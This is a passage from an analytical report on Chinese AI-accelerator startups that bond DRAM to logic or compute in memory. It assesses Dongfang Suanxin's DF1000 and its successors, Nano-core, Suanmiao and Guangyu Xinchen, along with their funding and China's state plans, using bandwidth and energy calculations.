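With this many contacts, the DRAM itself becomes the bottleneck. DRAM divides its cells into banks. To read data, a bank copies a whole row of cells into a line of amplifiers and then passes it out in pieces. It needs tens of nanoseconds before it can open another row. An ordinary DRAM chip has few output lines, so most of its banks sit idle most of the time. A stacked chip has to keep many banks active at once. If each bank fed 128 lines, the chip in the example would need 400 banks working in parallel. Every bank needs its own amplifiers and control circuits, which take up area that could otherwise store data.

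### What stacking costs in capacity and heat

At ISSCC in 2022, Alibaba presented an early Chinese design that bonded DRAM to logic, a chip for recommendation systems. It stored 64 megabits per square millimetre, which suggests how little one layer may hold. Or-Bach, who has an interest in the technology as head of the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, says Alibaba claimed a more than thousandfold improvement in AI computing. Recommendation is a very favourable case for such a chip because it involves looking up a lot of scattered data and doing little arithmetic.

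At Alibaba's density, a layer of 800 square millimetres, about the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, holds 6.4 gigabytes. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it would need 22 such layers. If newer DRAM tripled the density, the model would still need eight. HBM has an advantage because its stacks sit beside the processor and add their own area, whereas the area of bonded DRAM is limited to that of the logic beneath it. Manufacturers can bond more layers, but each one needs connections through the silicon and adds to the risk of ruining the stack.

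The alternative is to spread the model over many chips. With 22 chips of one layer each, every chip reads only its own 6.4 gigabytes, which takes one millisecond at 6.4 terabytes a second. The group could therefore in principle produce 1,000 tokens a second for a single user.

The chips also have to combine their partial results. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version has 80 processing layers, and splitting each one across chips usually requires two exchanges, or 160 per token. Each exchange carries about 16 kilobytes, which a link of 900 gigabytes a second moves in about 20 nanoseconds. The delay in starting each transfer matters more. If each exchange takes 5 microseconds in total, 160 of them add 0.8 milliseconds per token and cut the speed to about 560 tokens a second. A stacked design with little memory per chip therefore depends heavily on how quickly its chips can communicate.

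Heat is harder to manage in a stack than on a flat chip. DRAM stores each bit as a small charge, which leaks away faster when the chip is hot. Standard DRAM refreshes its cells every 64 milliseconds, and twice as often above 85 °C, which leaves less time for reads. In a bonded stack, the DRAM lies against the logic, the main source of heat. If the DRAM is on top, that heat has to cross it to reach the cooler. Putting the logic on top avoids this, but the logic's power and signals then have to pass through the DRAM.

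Ma and Patterson's proposed remedy is to lower the clock speed and voltage. This works because switching power rises in proportion to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage. Lowering both by 20 per cent cuts switching power to 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.51 of its original level, while peak arithmetic speed falls by only a fifth.

Despite these difficulties, Chinese companies had a stacked-DRAM product on sale before the current startups launched theirs. *SunLune Technology P3J706-01 (Jasminer X4 ASIC) Stacked Embedded DRAM (SeDRAM) Memory Floorplan Analysis*, a teardown by TechInsights, reports a DRAM die from the Chinese company UNIC inside the Jasminer X4, a machine for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Ethereum mining consisted largely of reading memory at random, so it benefited from high memory bandwidth, much as decode does. However, a mining chip doesn't have to run many different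 AI models or work closely with other chips, so the teardown is better evidence that the bonding works than that the rest of an AI accelerator would.

### Dongfang Suanxin and the DF1000

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, founded Dongfang Suanxin in Shanghai in May 2024. The company made no public statement until 1 July 2026, when it opened a website and a social media account (Cao, 2026, *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls*). It launched the DF1000 chip twelve days later. By then it had more than 500 employees, according to iFeng's *全球首颗大算力3D芯片！东方算芯DF1000发布* (2026).

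The company gives these specifications:

- a 14 nm process
- 520 trillion floating-point operations a second (TFLOPS) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training
- 6.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth
- 900 gigabytes a second to other chips in the same system

Neither iFeng nor TrendForce, in *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026), gives the chip's memory capacity, power draw or die area. Capacity is the most serious gap, because a chip with 6.4 terabytes a second of bandwidth and 6 gigabytes of memory would be useful only in large groups, while one with 100 gigabytes could run a fairly large model alone.

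The DF1000's arithmetic throughput offers a clue to its logic area. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017 on a 12 nm process, reaches about 125 TFLOPS at 16 bits with a die of 815 square millimetres. A single-die DF1000 would need four times that throughput on a slightly older node. Some of that gain is achievable, since the chip needs no graphics circuits and can keep more of its data in the DRAM above. But a fourfold gain from one die would be remarkable, and it seems more likely that the product contains several logic dies. iFeng gives the memory bandwidth per card, which is consistent with either one logic die or several.

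By the stated figures, the DF1000 can perform 81 operations for every byte it reads, and Houmo's M50 can perform about 650 in its 16-bit format. When each weight takes two bytes, decode for one user needs only one operation per byte, so the DF1000 would use little more than 1 per cent of its peak. With about 80 users in a batch, it would use each weight it reads for all of them, which would keep its arithmetic units fully busy if key-value caches are ignored. The M50 would need about 650 users. The DF1000 is therefore much better balanced for decode, provided its stated bandwidth is accurate. However, Wei told China Daily that the company's current chips focus on training.

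Dongfang Suanxin internally estimates a speed of 500 tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Mujtaba reports. One DF1000 can't reach that for one user by ordinary decoding, which reads the whole model once per token. The chip could read the model at most 46 times a second at 16 bits per weight, 91 times at 8 bits and 183 times at 4 bits. The 500 tokens must be a total for several users or chips, or depend on a technique that produces more than one token per pass. At 16 bits, a batch of 11 users would be enough if the model fitted in memory. Mujtaba gives no batch size or number of chips.

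The other estimate is 20 milliseconds per token for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Each user would get 50 tokens a second, a comfortable speed for a chatbot. At one byte per weight, the model takes 671 gigabytes, which would fill more than 100 layers of DRAM at Alibaba's density. The estimate must therefore be for a system of many chips, and we can't work out the speed of each chip without knowing how many there are.

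Dongfang Suanxin plans to sell whole systems. 爱集微 lists a server called the QY100, a tightly connected group of chips called the TY64, and a larger cluster called the HS512. The DF1000 comes as a module that follows OAM 2.0, an open standard for accelerator boards, so server makers should be able to fit it into existing designs, although customers still have to move their software.

The company says its supply chain is entirely Chinese. According to iFeng, this covers everything from wafer production through packaging and testing to servers and clusters, but neither iFeng nor TrendForce names the foundry or the DRAM supplier. The claim is also about the suppliers themselves, which may well use foreign machines.

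The launch publicity called the DF1000 the world's first "software-defined near-memory computing 3D chip". Earlier designs from Alibaba and Jasminer also placed DRAM on logic, so the claim to be first depends on the term "software-defined".

### What "software-defined" hardware does

Dongfang Suanxin uses "software-defined" to mean reconfigurable. A reconfigurable chip has a grid of arithmetic units with switches between them. Software sets the switches and chooses an operation for each unit, and the data then flow from one unit to the next without a new instruction for every step. A conventional processor has fixed circuits and needs instructions for each step.

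One stage of a language model might multiply a list of numbers by a table, add a second list and apply a simple function to the results. On a reconfigurable chip, software can assign a separate group of units to each of these three steps. Each group passes its results directly to the next, and all three work at the same time on different parts of the data. When the stage is finished, the chip loads another configuration and the same units do different work. TrendForce calls the simultaneous work spatial parallelism and the reuse of units time-division multiplexing.

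The benefit is higher utilisation, the share of its peak performance that a chip reaches in practice. A program that uses 40 per cent of a 520-TFLOPS chip gets 208 TFLOPS, and one that uses 70 per cent gets 364. The chip also moves intermediate results to and from memory less often. According to 爱集微, the DF1000's scheduler works on blocks of data called TensorTiles, fetches the next block while the chip computes on the current one, and doesn't use conventional caches.

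Guo Wei, a vice-president of the company, went further at the launch and credited dynamic reconfiguration with the 520 TFLOPS itself, according to *全球首颗软件定义近存计算3D芯片在上海发布* (金, 2026). That claim is harder to follow, because peak speed depends on how many multipliers a chip has and how fast they run. Reconfiguration could help indirectly, since one flexible unit may replace several specialised ones and leave room for more multipliers, but the switches and configuration memory also take up area.

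A few days later, the company's stand at an AI conference in Shanghai carried the slogan "14nm≈4nm", Eastmoney reported in *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026). Staff said the chip matched the performance of a foreign 4 nm process. But its peak arithmetic speed is only about half that of Nvidia's 4 nm H200, according to a comparison that TrendForce cites. The slogan could hold for work limited by memory bandwidth, or where the DF1000's utilisation is about twice the H200's. Reconfiguration would contribute little to bandwidth-limited work such as decode, because the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives, however well the software arranges them.

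Software is also the main risk of this approach. A compiler has to work out how to lay each model over the grid, and a poor layout leaves many units idle. Wei's group has worked on the problem since 2006 and has some commercial experience. 爱集微 reports that Tsingmicro, a company that grew out of the research, has produced reconfigurable chips in volume for small devices. But training a large model on hundreds of chips is a much harder compiler problem than running a small network on one.

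### Deliveries and later chips

It is unclear whether customers have received the DF1000. At the launch, the company said the chip was ready for mass production and would start shipping by the end of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia's future challenger?*). Four days later, after speaking to staff at the company's stand, Eastmoney reported that the chip was already being mass-produced and delivered. Mujtaba also described it as shipping. The staff may have meant early units for selected customers, which would fit with larger shipments later in the year. Neither statement included a customer or shipment figure.

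Dongfang Suanxin has announced two successors. The figures below are the company's, as Mujtaba reported them, and those for the later chips are targets.

| | DF1000 | DF2000 | DF3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 14 nm | 14 nm | not given |
| BF16 speed | 520 TFLOPS | 1,000 TFLOPS | 2,000 TFLOPS |
| 8-bit speed | not given | 2,000 TFLOPS | 4,000 TFLOPS |
| 4-bit speed | not given | 4,000 TFLOPS | 8,000 TFLOPS |
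| Memory bandwidth | 6.4 TB/s | 15 TB/s | 20 TB/s |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 900 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s | 3,200 GB/s |
| Date on the roadmap | late 2025 | late 2026 | late 2027 |

The DF2000 is supposed to have nearly twice the DF1000's arithmetic speed on the same process. A better layout or a faster clock might provide some of the gain, but most would probably have to come from more silicon. The company's packaging plan, Infinity Chiplet, is meant to add it by placing stacks of memory and logic side by side in one package, an arrangement the company calls "3.5D+". The plan also moves some storage from the logic die into the DRAM above, which frees area for arithmetic, and uses the edges that HBM would have occupied for links to other chips. More silicon raises each package's cost and heat output, though, so doubling the speed this way on 14 nm is worth less than doubling it with a new process.

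iFeng and TrendForce both expected the DF2000 to launch in the fourth quarter of 2026. Wei told China Daily in July that the next generation should tape out, meaning that the finished design goes to the factory, by the end of the year. The two plans are hard to reconcile if "launch" means a chip that customers can buy, because production, packaging and testing usually take many months after tape-out.

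The roadmap puts the DF1000 in late 2025, but the company launched that chip in July 2026 and promised shipments by the end of the year, so the roadmap's dates may refer to tape-out or first silicon. If they do, and the DF2000 follows the same pattern, it would launch publicly around mid-2027 and ship in volume near the end of that year. The DF3000 would then reach customers in late 2028. As of early December 2026, it is not clear that the DF2000 has taped out.

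TrendForce, citing the newspaper Securities Times, puts the company's valuation at 12.3 billion yuan, about $1.8 billion, after a funding round in April 2026. The company first showed a product three months later. The state-backed National AI Industry Investment Fund is a shareholder, and funds linked to the internet companies Meituan and Didi and the phone maker Xiaomi also invested. All three companies run their own AI models, so they could also become customers.

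### Nano-core's combination of stacking and CIM

Nano-core (微纳核芯) uses both CIM and stacked DRAM in the same product family. The company was founded in 2021 and grew out of a Peking University research institute in Zhejiang province. According to TechNode's *AI inference chip startup Nano-core Chip raises over RMB 1 billion* (2026), its chips combine 3D near-memory computing, CIM and processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that designers can use without buying a licence. In such a design, the DRAM stores the model, SRAM arrays on the logic die do the multiplications, and the RISC-V processors control the work and handle operations that don't suit the arrays.

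The two techniques save energy at different stages of inference. Take the same coarse figures as for Houmo: 10,000 picojoules to fetch data from external DRAM and 55 to read it from SRAM and compute with it, which CIM cuts to 5.5. Suppose also that stacking makes a DRAM fetch ten times cheaper, at 1,000 picojoules. The energy for each use of a weight would then be:

| | Ordinary DRAM, no CIM | Ordinary DRAM, with CIM | Stacked DRAM, no CIM | Stacked DRAM, with CIM |
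|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one user | 10,055 pJ | 10,006 pJ | 1,055 pJ | 1,006 pJ |
| Decode, 50 users | 255 pJ | 206 pJ | 75 pJ | 26 pJ |
| Prefill, 1,000 tokens | 65 pJ | 16 pJ | 56 pJ | 7 pJ |

For a single user, stacking provides almost all of the energy saving, and CIM adds about 5 per cent. During prefill, CIM provides most of the saving. With 50 users, both matter, and together they cut energy use to about a tenth. The combination makes most sense for servers with moderate batches and for devices that process long prompts.

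This calculation leaves out the time and energy needed to write weights into the SRAM arrays during decode. An array has to store a weight before it can multiply by it. When decoding for one user, the chip would write each weight into an array, use it once and overwrite it. Unless the array can accept new weights while it computes, it has to stop multiplying during each write. Very fast DRAM makes this worse, since the arrays must take in weights as quickly as the DRAM delivers them. Nano-core could avoid the problem by running single-user decode on ordinary multipliers, but it would lose the benefit of CIM at that stage.

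The table above uses the upper end of Nano-core's claim that its SRAM arrays are five to ten times as energy-efficient as a conventional design. At the lower end, CIM would cut the 55 picojoules to 11, and the combined figure for 50 users would be 31 instead of 26. Halving the efficiency gain raises the combined figure by only about a fifth because DRAM accounts for a large share of the energy in both cases.

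The company has taped out its first three chips, which together are meant for both devices and data centres. It plans to send samples to customers and begin its first volume shipments in early 2027. The schedule is tight because a tape-out shows only that the design is complete. The chips still have to be shown to work, and customers usually test samples for months before they order in quantity. Any corrections would add time, since the factory would have to make a new version of the chip.

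Nano-core raised 1 billion yuan in a round announced in September 2026 and more than 1 billion yuan in another in October. JianTou Investment led the October round, and Hangzhou Capital and Kaitai Capital also took part. According to 吕, the company raised 3 billion yuan (about $440 million) over half a year. TechNode reports that the October money will fund product development and preparations for volume production.

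### Suanmiao and Guangyu Xinchen

Suanmiao (算苗科技) focuses more narrowly on inference. It stacks a DRAM wafer directly on a logic wafer and expects to produce its first chip in volume in 2027, according to Caixin's *国产芯片公司算苗科技一年融资近20亿元 预计第一代产品2027年量产* (2026). In October 2026 its founder, Wang Fuquan, announced a valuation of 12 billion yuan, almost the same as Dongfang Suanxin's in April, though Suanmiao has no chip in volume production yet. Investment companies owned by the Beijing city government and one of its districts led the latest rounds, and the money is meant to build ties between Suanmiao and suppliers in the Yizhuang development zone.

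Guangyu Xinchen, based in Shanghai, makes stacked processors for devices outside the data centre. In August 2026 it said that its TC1000 series had moved from testing the first silicon to "mass-production deployment" (Hsiao, 2026, *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip*). If so, it is further along than Nano-core or Suanmiao. But a device chip can be smaller than a server accelerator, which makes it easier to cool and reduces the silicon lost to each defect. Guangyu Xinchen's progress is therefore only weak evidence of when a large stacked chip will be ready.

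| Company | Design | Stage claimed by the company | Funding or valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongfang Suanxin | Reconfigurable logic bonded to DRAM, for data centres | DF1000 launched; shipments due by the end of 2026 | Valued at 12.3 billion yuan (April 2026) |
| Nano-core | SRAM CIM with 3D near-memory computing, for devices and data centres | Three chips taped out; samples due in early 2027 | About 3 billion yuan raised in half a year |
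| Suanmiao | DRAM wafer on logic wafer, for inference | Volume production expected in 2027 | Nearly 2 billion yuan raised in a year; valued at 12 billion |
| Guangyu Xinchen | 3D near-memory computing, for devices | In "mass-production deployment" since August 2026 | Unclear |

Of these four companies, only Nano-core says it computes in memory in the strict sense. It does so in SRAM on the logic die, and the DRAM above only stores data. Guangyu Xinchen calls its chips near-memory processors. Suanmiao's stacking is also a near-memory technique, although its logic die could in principle contain CIM arrays.

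Dongfang Suanxin calls the DF1000 a near-memory chip, but 爱集微 also attributes a "digital compute-in-memory" approach to it, and Mujtaba mentions in-memory processing. The confusion may come from the company's origins, since Wei's group at Tsinghua earlier developed ReDCIM, a research chip that does compute in memory. The published account of the DF1000 describes separate layers of logic and DRAM joined by copper contacts, and the chip's bandwidth advantage comes entirely from that connection.

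## The case that new designs can replace advanced processes and HBM

Founders and managers at these companies argue that China can run large AI models competitively without leading-edge factories or HBM. Wei Shaojun of Dongfang Suanxin is the most prominent advocate. Houmo and Yizhu (亿铸科技), another Chinese startup, make a related case for CIM. State bodies have bought shares in several of the companies and included the technology in their plans, though often for other reasons.

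### The argument and its premises

At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. AI chips increasingly do inference instead of training.
2. In decode, memory bandwidth limits the chip, and much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.
3. Stacking DRAM on the processor, or computing inside the memory array, removes much of this limit.
4. China can make such chips on processes it already has.

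If all of this is true, a Chinese chip made on an older process can compete in a large and growing part of the market, and the US restrictions on HBM and advanced nodes matter much less there.

A Dongfang Suanxin manager argued much of this case in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where the DF1000 won one of the four top awards. According to 朱 (2026), in *魏少军挂帅、荣获SAIL奖，东方算芯3D近存计算能否破解“内存墙”？*, the manager said that chipmakers now hardly mention raw computing power at their launches and compete instead on how many tokens a whole system produces for a given amount of power and how quickly users get them. The manager argued that bandwidth matters more as the work shifts from training to inference.

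The manager gave no figures for that shift, but it is plausible because a company trains a model once and then runs it for every user. Part of training has also come to resemble inference. In reinforcement learning, a model uses decode to generate large numbers of answers, then learns from the ones that score well.

During decode, the manager said, a chip often uses all its memory bandwidth but perhaps only 20 to 30 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. That figure must apply to batches, because serving a single user would take 1 per cent or less. The percentages that TrendForce cites imply that Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can perform 206 operations for each byte it reads. At 16 bits per weight, each user in a batch requires one operation per byte. If we ignore key-value caches, 25 per cent use means a batch of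 about 50 users, which is a realistic load for a commercial service.

When decode uses only 25 per cent of a chip's arithmetic capacity, a designer could remove three quarters of the arithmetic units without slowing decode, so the chip could be made on an older process. The manager also said that performance rises in proportion to bandwidth. That holds until bandwidth has grown fourfold, when arithmetic becomes the limit.

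The DF1000 has about half the H200's arithmetic speed and a third more bandwidth. If the announced specifications are accurate and the model fits in its memory, the DF1000 would decode a third faster than the H200 when serving the same 50 users, using just over 60 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. Its speed advantage would shrink above about 80 users per chip and disappear at about 108.

The manager also concluded that producing more tokens with the same time and power makes each token cheaper, which lets software companies try more ideas. AI coding is already a large market, and finding the next one will take many costly experiments. But the price of the chip matters too. A card that produces a third more tokens but costs twice as much raises the hardware cost per token by half.

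Nvidia's products support the view that bandwidth is a bottleneck. At the end of 2025, Nvidia adopted Groq's SRAM-based processor, the LPU. By 朱's figures, the current version reads 150 terabytes a second, 23 times as much as the DF1000, but holds only 500 megabytes. A rack of 256 LPUs has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, too little for the full versions of today's leading models. The Dongfang Suanxin manager presented stacked DRAM as a compromise, with much more capacity than the LPU and more bandwidth than other Chinese AI chips. No capacity figure has been published, but the capacity claim is plausible because one large layer at the density of Alibaba's 2022 chip would hold almost 13 times as much as an LPU.

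Xu Fang, Yizhu's co-founder and president, advocates combining CIM with 3D packaging and stacked DRAM, and the company has taped out its first chip. In a promotional account, 今日热点网's *亿铸科技发布通用存算一体三大定律，探索 AI 算力演进新路径* (2026), the company says tests show about twice the performance of mainstream cloud GPUs at a fifth of the power and a sixth of the cost.

Those figures amount to ten times the performance per watt and twelve times the performance per yuan. The account does not specify the GPU or the model used for the comparison, and its figures are hard to reconcile. According to the account, moving data takes about 100 times as long as computing. At that ratio, a chip that eliminated data movement would be about 100 times as fast, while a chip only twice as fast would still spend 98 per cent of its time moving data. Either the ratio describes an extreme case, or Yizhu's design removes only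 about half the wait.

Wei himself is the main source for the premise about manufacturing. He told 崔 (2026), in *每秒520万亿次浮点运算 我国自研AI芯片取得架构突破*, that his approach needs neither the most advanced process nor the high-capacity memory now under international restrictions.

China has factories for mature processes, but they depend heavily on foreign machines. Ye, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Challenges and Opportunities for Semiconductor Equipment Facing 15th Five-Year Plan* that Chinese equipment makers can provide basic support for mature processes but remain weak in advanced ones. By their figures, five American, Japanese and Dutch companies hold about three quarters of the Chinese equipment market. China can therefore use mature processes today, but it might not be able to keep them running if foreign supplies stopped.

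### Wei's claim to rival Nvidia's 4 nm chips

Wei made a bolder claim at an industry conference in Beijing in November 2025, eight months before the DF1000's launch. He said that a Chinese processor with 14 nm logic bonded to 18 nm DRAM could match Nvidia's 4 nm chips. He put its speed at 120 TFLOPS and its efficiency at 2 TFLOPS per watt, and said it outperformed Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020. The Tom's Hardware article *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* also reports that he withheld technical details and did not confirm that a working chip existed.

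The claim fails on speed. DQ India's *China claims new architecture using 14nm logic and 18nm DRAM* points out that the A100's official specification is up to 312 TFLOPS. Wei's chip, at 120 TFLOPS, would reach 38 per cent of that, and the 4 nm H200 is about eight times as fast as Wei's chip. Wei may have had another number format in mind. The A100 reaches only 19.5 TFLOPS in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a chip with 120 would be much faster, but AI models rarely need that precision.

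The claim makes more sense if it refers to efficiency. At 2 TFLOPS per watt, the chip would need 60 watts to reach 120 TFLOPS. The other chips' figures below use their peak 16-bit speeds and maximum rated power:

| Chip | Process | Speed | Power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei's design (claimed) | 14 nm | 120 TFLOPS | 60 W (implied) | 2.0 TFLOPS/W |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 125 TFLOPS | 300 W | 0.4 TFLOPS/W |
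| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 312 TFLOPS | 400 W | 0.8 TFLOPS/W |
| Nvidia H200 | 4 nm | 989 TFLOPS | 700 W | 1.4 TFLOPS/W |

Wei's design would beat all three by this measure. Eight of the chips would have nearly the H200's arithmetic speed and draw about 480 watts. DQ India reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has similarly argued that China can reach cutting-edge performance by "stacking and clustering" chips. But eight small chips would have to exchange data constantly, so they would probably be slower than one large chip with the same total arithmetic speed.

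The claimed speed needs no breakthrough, since the V100 reached about the same speed on a similar process in 2017. The claimed efficiency is much harder to explain because it is almost five times the V100's.

Stacked memory accounts for little of that difference. The V100 reads 900 gigabytes a second, which takes about 29 watts at 4 picojoules per bit. If moving that data took no energy, the V100's power would fall by only about a tenth. Most of the gain would have to come from the logic, such as from lower voltage, simpler control circuits and the absence of graphics hardware. This may be possible for a chip that only does AI arithmetic, but neither Tom's Hardware nor DQ India cites a measurement to support it.

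It is also odd that both numbers measure arithmetic, since the argument for stacking rests on bandwidth. A chip with 120 TFLOPS could outperform an A100 in decode if it read its memory faster, but Wei did not give the bandwidth needed to make that comparison.

The DF1000 may be a larger product based on the same design. Its 520 TFLOPS is a little over four times the speed of the chip Wei described, which is consistent with the DF1000 probably containing several logic dies. If it also achieved 2 TFLOPS per watt, it would draw about 260 watts at peak speed, so a published power rating would help test Wei's claim.

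### Leaving Nvidia's path

Wei told 崔 that AI chips had so far followed two routes and that his company had chosen a third. Specialised chips did well early on, but he thinks they are too inflexible when AI algorithms change markedly every two or three months. General-purpose graphics processors like Nvidia's are flexible, but they need more advanced manufacturing processes to become faster, and geopolitics has obstructed China's access to those. The third route, a reconfigurable chip with stacked memory, is supposed to offer flexibility without the newest process.

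He is probably too quick to dismiss specialised chips. Google trains and runs its largest models on specialised processors such as Ironwood. Language models have changed a great deal, but most of their computation is still multiplication by large matrices, which specialised chips do well. Reconfigurable hardware would help more with the operations between those multiplications, where new models differ most.

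Wei's other reason for leaving Nvidia's path is software. Developers write most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. At the Beijing conference, he described a "deep pit" of mutual dependence, in which developers adapt their models to Nvidia's chips and Nvidia adapts its chips to the models. Even good alternative designs then have almost no chance of being adopted. Wei thinks China would lose control of its own AI development if it stayed in this system, and he wants it to abandon US technology routes altogether.

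Xu, by contrast, thinks better software usually beats more efficient specialised hardware, so Yizhu promises compatibility with CUDA and with PyTorch, the most widely used open framework for building AI models. Dongfang Suanxin also supports the mainstream frameworks, despite Wei's talk of a break. Yizhu's approach looks more practical in the short run, because customers are more willing to try a chip that runs their existing programs. But it would leave Nvidia setting the standard that Chinese companies have to follow.

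At the Shanghai conference, Wei said Chinese AI chips must get past three walls: computing power, memory and communication between chips. Stacked DRAM directly addresses only the memory wall. Dongfang Suanxin relies on reconfiguration for computing power and on its links between chips for communication, so it needs more than a good memory design to compete with Nvidia's whole systems.

### State money

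Shareholdings are the best evidence of state interest in these chips, because they put public money at risk. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a shareholder in Dongfang Suanxin, has 60 billion yuan (about $8.8 billion). On 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, head of the science and technology department at China's industry ministry, said the fund had already invested in a number of good projects. But he did not name the companies or give amounts, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

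The size of the fund's stake in Dongfang Suanxin is therefore unclear. If the fund had bought a tenth of the company at its April valuation, it would have spent 1.23 billion yuan, or 2 per cent of its capital. That would be consistent with spreading money over many approaches, and would not mean that the fund expected this one to replace the others. Without published amounts, we also can't compare the fund's support for stacked chips with its support for conventional AI processors or memory. As a rough guide to scale, the 3 billion yuan that Nano-core raised from all its investors in half a year equals 5 per cent of the fund's capital.

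With Houmo, China Mobile has provided more than money. Its funds invested in a round worth hundreds of millions of yuan in July 2024, according to Gasgoo's *HOUMO.AI nabs hundreds of millions of yuan for AI chip development* (2024). At the same time, China Mobile's research institute agreed to work with Houmo on what customers need, on models for small devices, on the design of new products and on software standards. The partners had several products in mind:

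- ready-made AI machines for government offices and companies
- AI PCs
- computing boxes for the home
- robots
- terminals for industrial inspection

China Mobile could sell many of these products to its own customers, so it has a commercial reason to support Houmo. The partnership is therefore good evidence of demand for CIM in small devices, but weak evidence that China Mobile expects CIM to replace data-centre accelerators, which none of these products would normally use.

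City governments have invested too, Beijing's in Suanmiao and Hangzhou's in Nano-core. Cities have other reasons to invest, such as attracting employers and suppliers, so their investment is weaker evidence for the technology.

Ye and colleagues list local support as one cause of overcrowding in the chip equipment industry. Local support and the prospect of stock market listings draw in new companies that copy existing products and poach each other's staff. More than five domestic companies now compete in almost every kind of equipment that China has learned to make. The market for stacked AI chips could also become overcrowded, since several startups with similar designs have raised large sums before shipping in volume.

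### National and local plans

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is the most prominent policy document to mention the technology. The draft put before the National People's Congress, China's legislature, in March 2026 has one sentence on it, in a box on new industries, calling for breakthroughs in *cunsuan yiti*, three-dimensional integration and optoelectronic integration, and for their practical use. In its broad sense, *cunsuan yiti* covers both Houmo's arrays and Dongfang Suanxin's stacks.

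The same entry first calls for improving mature processes, expanding China's ability to manufacture on advanced ones and developing high-density memory. In the main text of the adopted plan, the government promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits in general. It wants both new designs and better processes.

In October 2026 the Communist Party's commission for cybersecurity and informatisation repeated the sentence about the three technologies in a national plan, according to 第一财经's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026). A month earlier, Beijing's city government had listed compute-in-memory (*cunsuan yiti*) chips, silicon photonics and advanced packaging among the frontier technologies to master in its digital economy plan, according to 第一财经's *北京：攻关掌握存算一体芯片、硅基光电子、先进封装与芯粒(Chiplet)、高性能光互联等前沿芯片技术* (2026).

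The repetition shows that the technology is well established on official lists, but listing it requires little commitment from the government. Companies still find the listing useful. Yizhu, for example, cites the Five-Year Plan in its publicity as a sign that a decisive period for Chinese computing hardware has begun.

Shenzhen's research programme for 2026 is more specific about which kinds of project the city will support. The AI chip section of *2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划重点支持方向* prioritises research on new processor architectures, including CIM and near-memory computing. The city wants low-power chips for Chinese language models, humanoid robots, drones and smart devices.

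Shenzhen is also funding the technologies that these designs are supposed to make unnecessary. The programme supports research on HBM, hybrid bonding and interface designs for HBM4. It also covers gate-all-around transistors, which the newest processes use, and light sources for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest chip features. Officials would have less reason to fund all of these if they were confident that stacked chips could replace HBM and advanced processes. They appear to be hedging, which is sensible while the new designs remain unproven.

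### Security and efficiency as motives

The people and institutions that support these chips give different reasons for doing so:

| Source | What it supports | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Wei, in 崔 | Reconfigurable chips with stacked memory | Obstructed access to advanced processes and restricted memory |
| Ye and colleagues | New approaches to chipmaking, including 3D integration | US export controls |
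| Five-Year Plan | Many chip technologies, including *cunsuan yiti* | Technological self-reliance |
| Shenzhen's programme | CIM and near-memory computing | Low power consumption |
| China Mobile and Houmo, in Gasgoo | CIM for small devices | New products that run large models locally |

Ye and colleagues discuss the controls most explicitly. Writing in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, they list the US rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 and describe them as an attempt to cut China off from high-end chips. They argue that China's old strategy of catching up and replacing foreign products has left the country dependent on foreign technology. They recommend "path innovation" instead, in which China develops several approaches of its own to compete with the established one.

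Their examples show that such a strategy need not involve CIM, which they don't mention. They discuss 3D integration, which Dongfang Suanxin's approach needs, but give more detail on FDSOI, a way of making transistors on a thin insulated layer of silicon. They say it needs 20 per cent fewer types of equipment than today's standard transistors, and lithography machines one or two generations less advanced. FDSOI addresses the shortage of advanced manufacturing more directly than stacked memory does, because it improves the transistors themselves.

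The Five-Year Plan is less direct. Its opening chapter warns of protectionism, "hegemonism" and fiercer rivalry between great powers, but doesn't name the United States. The ministries' plan for electronics manufacturing, published in September 2026, uses similar language. In Xinhua's *“十五五”如何推动电子信息制造业跃升* (周, 唐 and 李, 2026), an expert at a research institute under the industry ministry says the ministries' plan aims to remove chokepoints and build an industrial base under China's own control. The article quotes the plan's call for new computing architectures for large AI models but doesn't mention CIM. Officials are plainly concerned about US pressure, but these documents don't single out CIM or stacked memory as the answer.

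Wei's group began its research on reconfigurable chips in 2006, and Witinmem and Houmo both started before the October 2022 controls. China Mobile published its white paper two years before the United States restricted HBM. Saving energy and bandwidth was therefore reason enough to work on these designs before the controls made them strategically useful. This helps the proponents' case, because designs with those benefits could keep their customers even if Chinese companies regained free access to HBM. Witinmem's sales and Houmo's product wins already suggest that this is true for small devices. For data centres, the argument still depends on announced specifications.

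## The case that these chips leave the gap in place

Wei Shaojun makes the boldest claims for stacked chips, but he also concedes much of the case against them. In July 2026, he acknowledged that stacking several layers of silicon often lowers manufacturing yield, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by TrendForce. He also said that limited access to advanced nodes remains the Chinese industry's basic constraint and ultimately caps its performance. Doubters also expect foreign companies to use the same techniques with better transistors, and they think software and stronger rivals will keep many customers away from the startups.

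### Yield and the process node

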